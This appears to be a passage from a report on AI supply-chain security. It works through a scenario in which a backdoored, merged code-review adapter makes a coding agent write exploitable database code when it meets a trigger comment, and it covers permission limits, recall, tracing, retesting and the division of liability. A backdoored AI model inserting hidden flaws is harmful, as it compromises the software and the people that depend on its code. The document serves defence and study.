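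Sometimes permissions are the only effective control. In the invented figures from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the model and its filters stop none of the requests for documents that a user has no right to see. Checking the user's permissions for each document cuts the share of these requests that succeed from 100% to 2%.

The software firm could run its coding agent without internet access or stored credentials, let it install only approved packages, and require a person to approve its changes before they enter a product. Those limits would stop a backdoor from sending credentials to an outsider or downloading a program, but the agent could still write exploitable database code because it has to be allowed to write code. The person approving the changes would have to notice the flaw.

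If such limits stopped 80% of the harm from attacks that the three earlier layers had missed, the 5% in the example would fall to an equivalent of 1%. This works only if the shared failure does not also remove the limits, so the firm should give control of permissions to somebody other than the administrator who manages the weights. The limits also make the system less useful. An agent without internet access cannot look up current documentation, and the input and output filters wrongly stop some ordinary requests (4.9% in the same invented example).

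### Recalling a compromised adapter

The software firm could not find the backdoored code-review adapter in its inventory because it had downloaded a merged adapter whose page did not list the adapters it was made from. A proper recall would require revoking the bad adapter, tracing its descendants, testing them and replacing any that cannot be trusted.

The hosting platform has removed the code-review adapter, but this doesn't affect existing copies, and their signature is still mathematically valid. To revoke those copies, users' software also needs to check a list of withdrawn hashes. Cancelling the maker's signing key would be a cruder solution, because it could make users reject the maker's sound models too.

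A warning about an unsafe model may have little effect if the model is not removed. Nguyen and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier still appeared in 594 places across 449 code repositories and in 82 hosted applications, even though a security database had flagged it for its unsafe file format. Five repositories shipped it inside container images.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) compared how model publishers and users respond to a suspected flaw in a parent model. Both groups ran tests, but publishers traced dependencies and assessed the impact, while users gave priority to fixing the problem. The most serious obstacles to tracing for both groups were undocumented base models and information scattered across different sites.

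The firm can't fix the problem until it knows which of its models are affected. Ogawa's method would not help, because it excludes merges. Watermarks hidden in a model's output might not help either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that current watermarks can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging. But if the maker of the merged adapter says which two adapters it combined, the firm can repeat the merge and compare the result with its own copy. The platform should therefore keep the withdrawn adapter for investigators after it blocks public downloads.

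The laptop model is a descendant only because it was trained on the agent's written solutions. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with the exact versions of the model, prompt template and other components that produced it. With these tags, the firm could list every solution the agent wrote while using the adapter, then find which models were trained on those solutions and which products contain the agent's code.

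The firm now knows the trigger, so it can retest both models without searching for an unknown backdoor. It can give each model thousands of different database tasks containing the comment, with the same quantised files and templates that its engineers use. If a model writes no exploitable code in 3,000 such tasks, the firm can be 95% confident that the known trigger works on fewer than about 0.1% of similar tasks. The result does not rule out a second backdoor by the same attacker.

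If the agent still responds to the comment, training it on correct answers to the trigger would probably suppress the known behaviour but might leave anything else the attacker planted. The firm would do better to discard the merged adapter, start again from the base model and the Python adapter, and repeat its own training. Even if the laptop model does not respond to the comment, the firm should probably replace it too, since it passed a test for only one trigger and costs little to retrain.

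The firm must also review the code the agent has already written. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar recall in a scenario that begins in late 2028, when attackers poison a developer's training data. The developer later discovers that its widely used coding agent has been inserting flaws for nine months. By then nobody can tell which code is compromised, so companies and governments rewrite years of infrastructure. Records of what the agent wrote would have left them with much less code to check.

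### Who is answerable

The recall involves the attacker who made the code-review adapter, the account that merged it, the platform that hosted both files and the firm that used the result. None of them sees the whole chain, and each may see only the part it controls. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that spreading responsibility this way makes it hard to set standards or assign legal liability. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had just 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the exact percentage means little, but they worked in fields such as finance and defence, where one might expect better records.

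The European Union's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, normally the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. A provider would usually need both supply-chain controls and model tests to meet that requirement.

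The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not settle who pays for the software firm's recall.

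It is reasonable to place the burden on developers because they choose the training data and can inspect it, which their customers usually can't. Banerjee and Aarne direct their security proposals at the developers of the most advanced models and would not hold smaller developers to the same requirements. They also doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough investment, and want the US government to run test attacks and publish voluntary standards. However, the developer of an open model cannot control what others later merge into it. In the recall, the base model's developer did nothing wrong, and the two people who made and merged the bad adapter might have been too small for these proposals to cover.

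A hosting platform can act for many users at once. It can scan each upload, require uploaders to name every parent model, and, when it withdraws a model, notify the owners of models derived from it. But it cannot reliably tell from a scan whether a model has a backdoor, and if it had to guarantee the behaviour of three million models, it might stop hosting work from small developers.

Users know what a model will do in their own systems and what permissions it has, and only they can test the final combination of base model, adapter and template. But they usually have the least information about where its components came from. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that platforms' protections are often partial and leave users with much of the responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues favour safer defaults and checks built into the software that loads models, which would protect users who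 never think about the problem.

Dividing the duties by what each party can control would make the most sense. Developers and people who modify models would be responsible for the data they used and the accuracy of the records they signed. Hosts would be responsible for preserving those records and acting on withdrawals, and users for testing the assembled system and limiting its permissions. This division would not guarantee compensation, because the owner of the account that merged the two adapters may be anonymous and have no money. In that case, the software firm would pay for the recall unless another supplier had agreed by contract to cover it.
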